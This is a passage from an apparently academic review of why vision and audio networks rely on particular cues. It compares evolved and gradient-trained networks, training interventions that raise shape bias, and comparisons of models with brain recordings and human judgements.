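The second reviewer considered the method a rediscovery. Hinton and Nowlan had much earlier let networks inherit some connections and learn the rest, and a 2020 algorithm called ES-MAML already combined an evolutionary outer loop with gradient descent inside it. The reviewer also suggested that the networks might have learned faster because evolution had pushed apart their activations for all the items, whatever the items were. Gradient descent would then only have to attach the right attributes to inputs that were already distinct, and would not need to learn the broad categories first. If this is right, the evolved bias had little to do with the structure of the plants and animals.

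The first reviewer also suggested evolving the networks on many related tasks and then testing them on a new one. For questions about salience, a closer copy of the fly experiment would be even more useful. Starting weights would evolve in two worlds, one where colour was the reliable cue and one where shape was, and the descendants would then be trained on data where both cues worked equally well. Midler and Pan Vazquez did not put two cues in competition, so their results concern how fast and in what order networks learn, not which feature they end up relying on.

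### Pictures that people bred

Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by selection, which evolved the networks that generated them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained other networks by gradient descent to produce the same pictures, and found a striking contrast between the evolved and trained networks.

Each Picbreeder network draws one picture. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the parents' networks. The program began with small networks and occasionally added units or connections. Visitors had no set target, so a picture that began to look like an egg could become a teapot if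 somebody liked the change.

One lineage led to a network that generates a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then built a second network with the same layers and units and trained it from random weights by gradient descent until its skull looked identical to the first.

Each unit also has some activation at every pixel, so the researchers could display each unit as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were an irregular patchwork, and the skull became symmetric only in the final output.

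The researchers also varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while most changes left it looking like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print but released all of them, and they describe the printed ones as representative.

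They call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces. For example, the network calculates the left and right halves of the skull separately, although one calculation would have worked for both. They call it "entangled" because parts that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the mouth also alters the outline. They hypothesize that conventional training by gradient descent tends to produce both faults, even in large models.

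A classifier with this problem might detect cows on grass in one way and cows on sand in a separate, poorer way. Its knowledge of cows would then fail to carry over to the beach, even if it had not relied on the grass itself. The skull networks can't be used to test this, because their training covered every pixel, which left no new inputs to fail on, and both networks gave the same answer everywhere. Comparing them shows the effect of changing a network's weights, which is relevant to further learning, but it doesn't measure reliance on one cue over another.

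The evidence from language models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 (2020) could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. They suggest that GPT-4 may have unified its arithmetic, or that more training examples may have hidden the fracture. This makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour alone, because although failures support it, a model could succeed and still have fractured arithmetic.

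The comparison itself is also limited. It covers the skull and two other pictures, and a network that has to draw only one skull gains little from encoding its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry as a general rule, but they did not test this. They did test whether the trained network's units only look disorganised because its concepts are spread over combinations of units. When they examined such combinations, or changed many weights at once in random directions, the results were again orderly for the evolved network and disorderly for the trained one.

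Human choice is harder to discount. People are drawn to symmetry and to recognisable objects, and Picbreeder's visitors decided which networks had descendants. People also judged whether changing a weight made a meaningful difference to the picture. The evolved network may therefore be well organised by human standards partly because people selected it by what they saw, which does not happen in natural selection.

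The two networks also arrived at the skull differently. The evolved skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps of its history, and they resembled a face before they resembled a skull. Each later picture inherited this structure and built on it. Kumar and colleagues compare the early appearance of symmetry to that of two-sided bodies in flatworms, which later animals inherited and modified. Gradient descent trained the other network from random weights to produce the finished skull directly.

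Earlier work by Woolley and Stanley helps to separate the effect of the path a search takes from the effect of the optimiser. They used the same evolutionary algorithm but gave it a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, with no people choosing between images. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that they too were fractured. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect the problem wherever a search has a single fixed objective, whether it uses evolution or gradient descent, but they leave open that gradient descent could avoid it if used differently. A possible test would be to train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in their original order, then change its weights to see whether the skull winks.

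## Training changes that alter which features networks use

Researchers can test what makes a network rely on a cue by training the same network twice and changing one thing between the runs. If the second network relies on a different cue, the change was sufficient to cause the difference, though other changes might have had the same effect. Most of these experiments try to make networks rely more on shape, and most measure success by shape bias, although that score has faults.

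### Making texture less predictive

One approach is to make texture useless during training. In 2018, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to give ImageNet's photographs textures unrelated to their categories. Training on these images increased a ResNet-50's shape bias, which shows that new pictures were enough to shift the network's preference without changing its architecture or learning rule.

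However, stylised training barely improved scores on the visual anagrams. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found only a modest gain with hidden shapes. They used 6,874 pictures of scenes whose contents also form one of 16 shapes, such as a cat or a teapot. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them, and one with stylised training did so in 14.3%. A network that can't use texture can still use small pieces of outline, which may be why it doesn't learn to combine distant parts of a picture.

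Augmentation, the random changes such as crops and colour shifts made to each picture during training, also affects which cues are useful. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) as evidence that data and augmentation can matter as much as architecture for texture bias. Small crops are a likely cause of this bias, since they often cut off an object's overall shape but keep its texture. Lu and colleagues avoided them for this reason.

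Park and colleagues varied the predictivity of texture by degrees. Each of their training pictures has a category $y$ and a texture $t$, and each texture belongs to one category. The two match with probability $p$. With $K$ equally common categories, the uncertainty about a picture's category is $\log_2 K$ bits. Seeing the texture leaves less uncertainty, and the difference is the information that the texture carries:

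$$\log_2 K-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2(K-1).$$

Here $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the texture matches, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other category is right when it does not match. The information is zero when the texture matches as often as expected by chance and greatest when it always matches.

In the first experiment, a small convolutional network learned to name four shapes that had four textures. After ordinary training, in which texture strongly predicted shape, it was right on 89.4% of pictures whose shape and texture matched, but on only 5.6% of those in which they conflicted. When Park and colleagues showed it random textures first, its accuracy rose to 81.2% on conflicting pictures and fell by less than two points on matching ones. A small vision transformer also relied on texture, scoring 3.8% on conflicting pictures after ordinary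 training. It scored 64.3% when training began with a mixture of pictures that emphasised structure.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues laid artificial textures over photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. They kept seven existing image representations fixed, including DINOv2's, and trained only a final classifier on each. The table shows the average share of pictures on which the classifier followed the object or the texture when the two conflicted.

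| How often texture matched in training | Information in texture (bits) | Followed the object | Followed the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, with degraded pictures | 3.32 | 5.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy fell by 12 points when the match between shortcut and label rose from 10% to 75%, and by about another 33 when it rose from 75% to 100%. Learning theory predicts the larger second drop, since a perfect shortcut leaves no errors to learn from.

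The last row shows that poor image quality was not enough by itself, because the texture still predicted the category in the degraded pictures. When Park and colleagues removed the texture at test time, the classifier trained on degraded pictures recognised only 12.9% of the objects, compared with 65.9% for the one trained with uninformative textures.

Training on uninformative textures changed which features networks used, but this benefit was also short-lived. Park and colleagues trained whole networks on the CIFAR-10 pictures. Networks that had seen textures match 10% of the time got 30.5% of conflicting pictures right, while those that had seen them match 75% of the time got 8.8% right. The researchers then trained both groups on pictures with a strong texture shortcut. The first group learned the shortcut, and its accuracy on conflicting pictures fell to 4.7% after one pass through the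 new pictures and to zero after 48.

### Pictures as an infant would see them

Lu and colleagues changed the quality of the training images without changing the link between textures and categories. Babies are born with blurred vision, weak sensitivity to contrast and poor colour vision, which all improve over years. The researchers collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and turned them into filters, which they call a developmental visual diet. Each pass through the training images represents a number of months, and the filters weaken as the simulated age increases.

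The filter for acuity is a blur. Its width in pixels is

$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x},$$

where $w$ is the width of the picture and $x$ is the acuity as a fraction, so that normal adult vision is 20/20. For a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal vision gives one of about 0.3. The filter for colour mixes a grey version of the picture with the original, and the share of the original grows with age.

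The contrast filter divides the picture into its frequency components and deletes every component whose power is below the threshold

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)} .$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest component, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity (from 0 to 1) at age $t$ in months, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants the researchers chose. Fine detail usually has much less power than broad patterns, so this filter also removes a lot of detail. But unlike a blur, it keeps strong fine components and deletes weak broad ones.

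Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. They also tested three versions of a training diet that limited the network's vision for different lengths of time and to different degrees. The version chosen for accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the version chosen for shape reached 90%. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers. All the test pictures were sharp and in full colour, so the networks had learned to use shape even when texture was visible.

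The diet improved recognition of hidden shapes more than stylised training had. The network with the strongest diet named 36.2% of them, but the one with the mildest diet named only 16.4%. The paper also reports lower scores for large models such as GPT-4o (15.2%), but the printed prompt is a request for an ImageNet label and doesn't mention a hidden shape, so the comparison between two ResNet-50s is better evidence for the diet.

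In one control, the researchers used the same filter settings but shuffled them in time, so that clear and degraded vision alternated at random. After the first 20 simulated months, shape bias was consistently lower than with the natural order. The order therefore contributed to shape bias beyond the effect of including degraded pictures.

The other control applied the filters separately. Shape bias was 85% with all three filters, 73% with contrast alone, 44% with acuity and colour, and 41% with acuity alone. Earlier studies of infant-like training focused on blur, but most of the effect here came from the contrast filter. Lu and colleagues trained only one network for each combination, so the small differences may be noise, but the gap between contrast and acuity is large.

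Park and colleagues found that degraded pictures did not help, but in their experiments the texture remained easy to use and predicted the category perfectly. The contrast filter removes much of the texture and leaves strong outlines, so it makes texture less available while the network is forming its first features. An intervention could therefore target predictivity, availability or both.

The later stages of training also differed. The version of the diet chosen for accuracy simulates four months of age per pass, so it reaches age 25 after 75 of its 300 passes, but its shape bias was still 70% at the end. Texture is a useful but imperfect cue in ordinary photographs, so continued training probably put less pressure on the network to return to texture than the artificial shortcut did.

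The network with the balanced diet had a strong shape bias by a simulated 20 months, close to the age at which children develop theirs. This match in timing is weak evidence that poor early vision gives children their preference for shape, because the researchers chose how many months each pass through the training data represents. By then, the network had also gone through 1.5 million labelled photographs ten times, which no infant does.

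Children born with cataracts offer more direct evidence. Some have lasting difficulty perceiving the arrangement of features in a face after surgeons remove the cataracts. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these children missed part of the normal slow development of vision. But the children also had almost no patterned vision in their first months, which could have caused the difficulty instead.

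### Infant-like training with video

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested a similar idea without labels. They trained networks mainly on about 35,000 frames from a head camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 32 months. During the first 30% of training, the images went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp in five stages. The rest of training used ordinary augmentation. Throughout training, the objective also rewarded networks for producing similar activations for adjacent frames, as did the objective that worked in the simulated chick chamber.

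The researchers trained a ResNet and a vision transformer with each of two methods of learning from unlabelled pictures, SimCLR and DINO. The table shows the resulting shape bias.

| Method and network | Infant-like order | Shuffled order | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 29.1% | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 45.1% | 34.2% | 41.1% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 19.2% | 10.1% | 19.1% |
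| DINO, ResNet | 24.0% | 21.7% | 19.3% |

The infant-like order produced the highest score in every row, but its advantage over standard training ranged from 0.1 to 9.3 points, and some of these differences are within the noise. We can't compare the percentages with those of Lu and colleagues, because this test used only three categories and calculated shape bias differently. The comparison with standard training also changed both the early filters and the reward for similar adjacent frames.

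A second test does not support the claim that these networks had become more shape-based. On black silhouettes, infant-like training did better than standard training in one of the four cases, equally well in two, and much worse in the fourth (41.1% against 54.4%, with chance at 33%).

The evidence that order matters is stronger for robustness. In a separate experiment on videos of single objects, Cai and colleagues measured errors on corrupted pictures relative to a reference, so lower scores are better. The grey-to-colour sequence scored 84.8%, the same stages shuffled scored 87.3%, full colour throughout scored 90.8%, and colour-to-grey scored 94.1%. Both groups thus found some benefit from the natural order, though the effect on shape was much smaller with video. One possible explanation is that Cai and colleagues did not include a contrast filter, which had the largest effect in the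 other study, but the data and training methods also differed.

### Scale and language

Some networks reach a high shape bias without special treatment of their pictures. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for three large models. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 learned to match about two billion pictures with their captions, and Imagen generates pictures from text. The second column of numbers gives accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other altered pictures.

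| | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% |

ViT-22B's score suggests that a large enough model trained on enough data can develop a strong preference for shape. But larger models are usually trained on more data, and comparing ViT-22B with smaller models does not separate the two effects. The ResNet-50s that Lu and colleagues trained reached similar scores with 1.5 million images, so a strong shape preference does not require great scale.

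The effect of language is equally hard to isolate. OpenCLIP's shape bias is well above that of an ordinary ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP also has a different architecture and was trained on far more pictures. The hidden-shape test compared models that were closer in architecture. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP named 16.7% of the shapes, about twice as many as the ordinary ResNet-50, but it had still learned from different pictures. Captions may encourage the use of shape because they mention objects and their relations more often than surfaces. Testing this explanation would require keeping the pictures fixed and varying what the captions describe.

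### Learning to model the whole picture

Imagen's shape bias of 99% seemed to have a different cause. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only to tell categories apart. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each category look like, then chooses the category under which a new picture is most probable. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested Imagen as a classifier in 2023 and suggested that its human-like behaviour could come from its generative objective or from the noise it learns to remove.

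Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank OpenCLIP's test pictures in the same way, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%, as the table shows. A blur of 2.5 pixels raised it to 96%. They did not retrain the model, so its features and weights were unchanged. Small inputs are therefore enough to explain most of Imagen's advantage. A high shape bias can also come from losing texture before the network processes the picture, without any learned preference for shape.

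The eye's optics and early visual processing also remove fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse. Wolff and colleagues calculate that a blur of about 2.5 pixels approximates human contrast sensitivity when someone sees a picture for 200 milliseconds. OpenCLIP's errors best matched human ones at the same blur. Some of the gap in the cue-conflict test may therefore reflect how much texture people could make out in the time they had.

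Imagen's score could still owe something to its objective. To test this separately, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* kept the architecture and the data fixed and varied only the objective. It used networks that assign a probability to every combination of a picture $x$ and a category $y$. This probability has two parts,

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

The first part improves when the network classifies a picture correctly, and the second when it assigns a high probability to real pictures. After adjusting for the different sizes of the two parts' gradients, the researchers weighted the first part by $1-\alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$. They trained 11 networks, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative).

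Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$ and reached nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. The paper omits the purely generative network's score as unreliable because that network never learned to categorise. According to the paper, the trend arises because a classifier can reduce its errors by using local texture, whereas a model of whole pictures does badly unless it captures how the parts fit together.

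In a further test that supports this explanation, the researchers used each network to adjust a cue-conflict picture step by step so that the network assigned it a higher probability. This weakened the texture and increased the share of shape answers in networks with $\alpha$ of at least 0.3, but had almost no effect in the purely discriminative network. A more generative objective is therefore enough to raise shape bias in this type of network, even though low resolution explains much of the earlier result with Imagen. This does not show that animals learn this way, because predicting pixels is not obviously closer than naming categories to what an animal does with a scene.

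### Hearing in altered worlds

The most complete experiment of this kind concerns hearing. In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, Francl and McDermott (2020) trained convolutional networks to locate sounds in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise. They passed every sound through a model of the human head and ears. They used a supercomputer to try about 1,500 architectures, according to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?*, and kept the ten best.

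People locate sounds with several cues. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and is louder there. The timing difference matters most for low frequencies and the loudness difference for high ones. The folds of the outer ear also change a sound's spectrum depending on the height of its source, and each person learns the changes their own ears produce. When experimenters put moulds in people's ears, the people can still tell left from right but become poor at judging height.

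The trained networks used all these cues much as people do. When Francl and McDermott replaced the simulated ears with another person's, the networks' judgements of height generally collapsed, but their left–right judgements barely changed. The networks had been trained only to locate natural sounds, without being fitted to human data. Their training included none of the clicks and noise bursts used in most of the tests.

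The researchers then trained new networks in three unnatural environments. One had no echoes, another had no background noise, and the third had only artificial sounds with a narrow range of frequencies. Each environment changed different aspects of how the networks located sounds.

The clearest change involved the precedence effect. If two clicks come from different places a few thousandths of a second apart, people hear one click, at the location of the first. Researchers had long suspected that this is an adaptation to echoes, which arrive later than the original sound and from a misleading direction. Networks trained in the natural world showed the effect, as did those trained in the world without noise and the world without natural sounds. Networks trained in the world without echoes did not show it at all, so echoes in training were necessary for these networks to develop it.

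Training on narrow-band sounds had its largest effect on the test with changed ears. These networks had probably not learned to use the spectral cues to height, because a narrow-band sound contains too few frequencies to reveal them. Training without noise mainly changed how much the networks benefited from a wider range of frequencies. All the networks trained in unnatural worlds were also less accurate on recordings from a real conference room.

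Gradient descent produced human-like use of several cues here because the training world had much the same difficulties as the real one. This is evidence that gradient descent does not always lead to cues that animals would not use. As with Dunlap and Stephens's flies, the reliability of the cues in the environment determined which ones the learner used. Photographs sorted into categories contain fewer of the situations in which relying on texture or background would fail.

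But the similarity does not show how people acquired their cues. Francl and McDermott point out that evolution and development are separate stages of optimisation in animals. They also optimised their networks in two stages, architecture search and weight training, but these do not correspond neatly to evolution and development. A network can therefore show that the precedence effect is a good solution in a world with echoes, but not whether people inherit or learn it. The same problem arises in vision. Randomised textures, a contrast filter and a partly generative objective can each raise shape bias, so the success of one of them does not show which, if any, operated in our ancestors or operates in infants.

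Unlike animals, the networks also learned from millions of sounds labelled with their true locations. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* describes a more plausible arrangement, in which a small inborn circuit trains a larger network. In one version, the circuit compares the loudness at the two ears and can tell left from right, but can't give an exact angle. The larger network learns from this coarse and noisy feedback. Such a circuit would fit through the genomic bottleneck more easily than a finished map of auditory space. If people learn to locate sounds this way, they learn from experience using feedback from an evolved circuit, which networks trained on labels alone lack.

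## Comparisons across many models with brains and human judgements

Researchers can also test whether, among hundreds of existing networks, the more accurate ones are more like a brain or a person. If they are, engineers who only want better classifiers will also produce networks that see more as animals do, and networks may rely less on shortcuts as accuracy improves. Early results suggested this, but later ones conflict.

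### How to score a network against a brain

Many of these comparisons use inferotemporal cortex (IT), a region of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. Experimenters show a monkey a set of pictures and record how strongly neurons there respond. They then run the same pictures through a network and take the activations $z(x)$ of one layer for each picture $x$. A linear fit finds the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that best convert these activations into the neurons' responses:

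$$\hat{y}(x) = Wz(x) + b .$$

The experimenters test the fit on pictures they did not use to find the weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, usually divided by the highest correlation that noise allows, since a neuron's response to the same picture varies a little from one showing to the next. Brain-Score, a public website, ranks networks this way.

A network can score high even if it and the neurons respond to different things. Suppose cows and pastures always appear together in the pictures, and a neuron responds to cows while a unit in the network responds to pasture. The unit will predict the neuron perfectly, even on new pictures from the same source. A comparison with a brain can therefore miss a shortcut for the same reason that an ordinary test score can.

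### Accuracy and the prediction of neurons

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks' Brain-Score results with their accuracy on ImageNet. The best predictions of IT neurons' responses improved up to an accuracy of about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in those responses. Above that accuracy, predictions became worse.

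They found a similar turn in a second group of several hundred networks from a public library. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the responses of IT neurons only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a clue to the cause. It tested 135 networks on recordings that show which part of a picture a neuron responds to. The monkeys looked at a fixed dot while each picture appeared in many positions, up to 256 for one monkey, so that every part of it fell in turn on the area the neurons cover. The neurons responded to faces, other objects, and surroundings that usually accompany faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted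 the neurons responded strongly to the background. This suggests that IT neurons and the networks both use context, but of different kinds.

These recordings are a narrow sample. They come from two monkeys that each saw 14 pictures, and the experimenters chose the recording sites for their response to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. But Linsley and colleagues found the same decline in three other sets of IT recordings made with different pictures.

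The shape of the trend is less certain. In the 2025 paper, the trend lines follow only the best-predicting networks at each level of accuracy, so a few unusual networks can move them. The researchers also looked for network properties that explained the scores. Below the turning point, accuracy and training set size both helped explain them. Above it, neither did, nor did the number of parameters or the type of architecture. This is partly to be expected, because highly accurate networks differ less in accuracy, which makes any correlation with it harder to detect.

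### A plateau instead of a decline

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found no such decline. They compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Most of the networks came from a suite in which architecture, size and amount of training varied systematically. Scores on these comparisons rose with scale and then levelled off, and the most accurate networks had the highest average scores, though by small margins.

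To summarise the trend, they fitted the curve

$$S = E - A\,(X+c)^{-\alpha},$$

where $S$ is the score, $X$ is the amount of data, computation or parameters, and the other letters are constants. With positive $A$ and $\alpha$, this curve can only rise towards $E$, so it could not have shown a decline. The plot of scores against accuracy doesn't depend on the curve, however, and it shows no reversal either.

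Linsley, Feng and Serre also used one of the eight datasets, a collection of monkey recordings from 2015, so differences in the brain data can't fully explain the disagreement. It probably comes partly from the choice of networks, and from whether researchers look at the best networks or the general trend. The evidence that greater accuracy eventually stops making networks more brain-like is stronger than the evidence that it makes them less brain-like.

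Architecture mattered most when models had little training. At that stage, a network whose design imitates the connections of the visual system scored well, while vision transformers lagged behind. With more training, the gap closed and some transformers overtook that network. Built-in bias and experience can thus compensate for each other, at least on this measure.

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence about causes, because the researchers trained their own networks and varied one factor at a time. The networks were all versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled pictures. The researchers used them to predict brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes, and magnetic recordings of brain activity from four others.

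Larger networks predicted the scans slightly better. A fiftyfold increase in size, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, raised the average correlation by about 11%, from 0.096 to 0.107. Longer training also helped, and predictions improved much earlier in training for the first visual areas than for frontal areas.

The content of the pictures also mattered. Raugel and colleagues trained three identical networks on 10 million pictures each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on photographs became the most brain-like, even in the first visual area of the cortex. Since only the pictures differed, this was an effect of experience. But the people in the scanner also saw ordinary photographs, in which objects appear in their usual surroundings, so the result doesn't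 show that the photographs taught the network to use core features.

### Maps of what people and networks use

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares which parts of a picture networks and people rely on, something neural recordings reveal little about. The human data come from an online game called ClickMe. The player sees a photograph and its category and marks the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object. These parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as early as possible. Averaging over players gives a map of the probability that a player marks each pixel. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. People mostly marked animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

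For each network, the researchers calculated an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the answer. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for a category, the map is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$, or how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. They ranked the pixels in the network's map and the players' map and correlated the ranks. Maps from two random halves of the players had a correlation of 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's correlation by 0.66.

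Of the 84 networks, DenseNet121 came closest to this human level, reaching 38% of it. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. Linsley, Feng and Serre repeated the comparison with more networks and smoothed gradients. The best match was a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny pixel changes designed to make it fail. It accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. According to their 2025 paper, these networks increasingly used background textures, overall image statistics and written labels in the pictures.

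Neither kind of map directly records what a perceiver relies on. In ClickMe, the partner was the network VGG-16, so players may have learned to mark whatever helped it. Fel and colleagues found the same decline with maps from an earlier version of the game in which both players were people, though that version covered only 200 pictures. Players also tend to mark the centre. A single average map used for every picture agreed with individual human maps better than half of the networks did.

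The gradient is also limited, because it measures the effect of a slight change, not of removing something. If a cow's outline and the pasture each give a network more than enough evidence, a slight change to either may hardly matter, although the network uses both. Adversarial training alters how a network responds to slight changes, so the adversarially trained network's high agreement could partly reflect a clearer map rather than a more human strategy.

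Networks may be giving more human answers even as they rely less on the parts of the picture that people use. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that agreement in behaviour kept improving with scale, while the prediction of neural responses levelled off.

### Training networks on the human maps

Fel and colleagues then added the ClickMe maps to training, a method they call the neural harmonizer. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the network minimises

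$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{category}} + \lambda\sum_i \big\lVert z(g_i)^+ - z(h_i)^+ \big\rVert .$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second, $g_i$ is the network's map and $h_i$ is the human map, both taken at several levels of blur. The function $z$ puts them on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only the parts with above-average importance. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the maps matter.

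Training a vision transformer this way raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human level and made it about 4% more accurate on ImageNet. The architecture stayed the same, so it was not what had kept the model from agreeing with people. The rise in agreement is unsurprising because the training rewarded it, so tests that the training did not reward are more informative.

In one of these, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of its most important parts. Harmonised networks improved with the amount revealed in much the same way as people, without being trained to. Among ordinary networks, the closest match to people was a BagNet, a type of network that almost completely failed the visual anagram test. Two systems can therefore improve similarly on this test while using pictures very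 differently.

In the other test, Linsley and colleagues found in 2023 that six harmonised networks predicted the activity of the IT neurons significantly better than any ordinary network, though they still explained only 50% to 60% of the variance. The harmonised ResNet-50 relied mostly on faces, heads and arms to predict the neurons' activity, while the ordinary one gave more weight to backgrounds and edges. This supports the view that training on human judgements moves a network towards the features that a primate brain uses. But the human maps emphasise animals' faces, and the recordings came from sites that respond to faces. The same test on neurons that respond most to other objects would show how general the improvement is.

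Harmonisation also does not explain how people came to use these features. It trains models to match the result of human evolution and experience, whereas the infant-like training programmes tried to reproduce part of the process.

### What a linear fit can miss

Another way to expose a hidden difference is to find pictures that a network cannot tell apart. Vision scientists call physically different stimuli metamers if a perceiver experiences them as the same, such as two mixtures of light that look the same shade of yellow. In papers from 2019 and 2023, Feather and colleagues applied the idea to networks, using "model metamer" for an image that a network treats as the same as another although people do not. Linsley, Feng and Serre list metamers among the parts of human perception that networks trained on recognition still fail to capture without special measures.

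If two pictures are metamers for a network, meaning that they produce the same activations $z(x)$, the linear fit must predict the same neural response to both, whatever its weights. If a monkey's neurons distinguish the pictures, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them. Sets of ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such pairs, so a network can score well on these sets and still fail to represent differences that are obvious to an animal.

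The score also depends heavily on the fit. Gokce and colleagues found that adding more recordings to the fit raised scores more than any change they made to the networks. For four of their datasets, the trend suggested that unlimited recordings would produce a perfect score. They accept that better prediction alone does not show that a network and a brain work the same way.

De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested whether networks with higher Brain-Scores perceive texture more like people do. They described 5,640 pictures by how often a network's features occur together, the kind of statistics that style transfer copies. A program then sorted the pictures into 47 groups, which the researchers compared with 47 classes based on people's descriptions, such as "striped" or "bumpy". The best network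 recovered about half of the information in the human classes. Across 12 convolutional networks, the correlation between the amount of information recovered and the average Brain-Score for vision was −0.13. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 in size to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Visual and semantic similarity

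A single score measures how closely a network agrees with people but doesn't show what they disagree about. *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a task in which a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. Given a tomato, a red ball and a loaf of bread, someone who groups foods together will exclude the ball, while someone who groups by appearance will exclude the bread.

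The researchers used 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. To obtain the same kind of choice from VGG-16, they took three pictures at a time, found the two whose activations near the end of the network were most similar, and counted the third as the odd one out. A statistical model then found a small number of dimensions that could predict the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

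Two raters judged whether each dimension was visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related") or mixed. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated in VGG-16 and four other networks. A separate check using text gave a similar result. VGG-16 also had dimensions for basic shapes, including round, boxy and tube-like ones, although it mostly follows texture in the cue-conflict test.

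A visual dimension is not necessarily a shortcut. Roundness, for example, is a more dependable property of balls than many of the facts people know about them. The people in this task also knew what the objects were for, while VGG-16 had only learned to assign 1,000 labels to photographs. The difference may therefore come from general knowledge rather than perception. The networks also made their choices by a fixed calculation that can't ignore appearance, whereas people can decide which kind of similarity to use.

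### Do large models converge?

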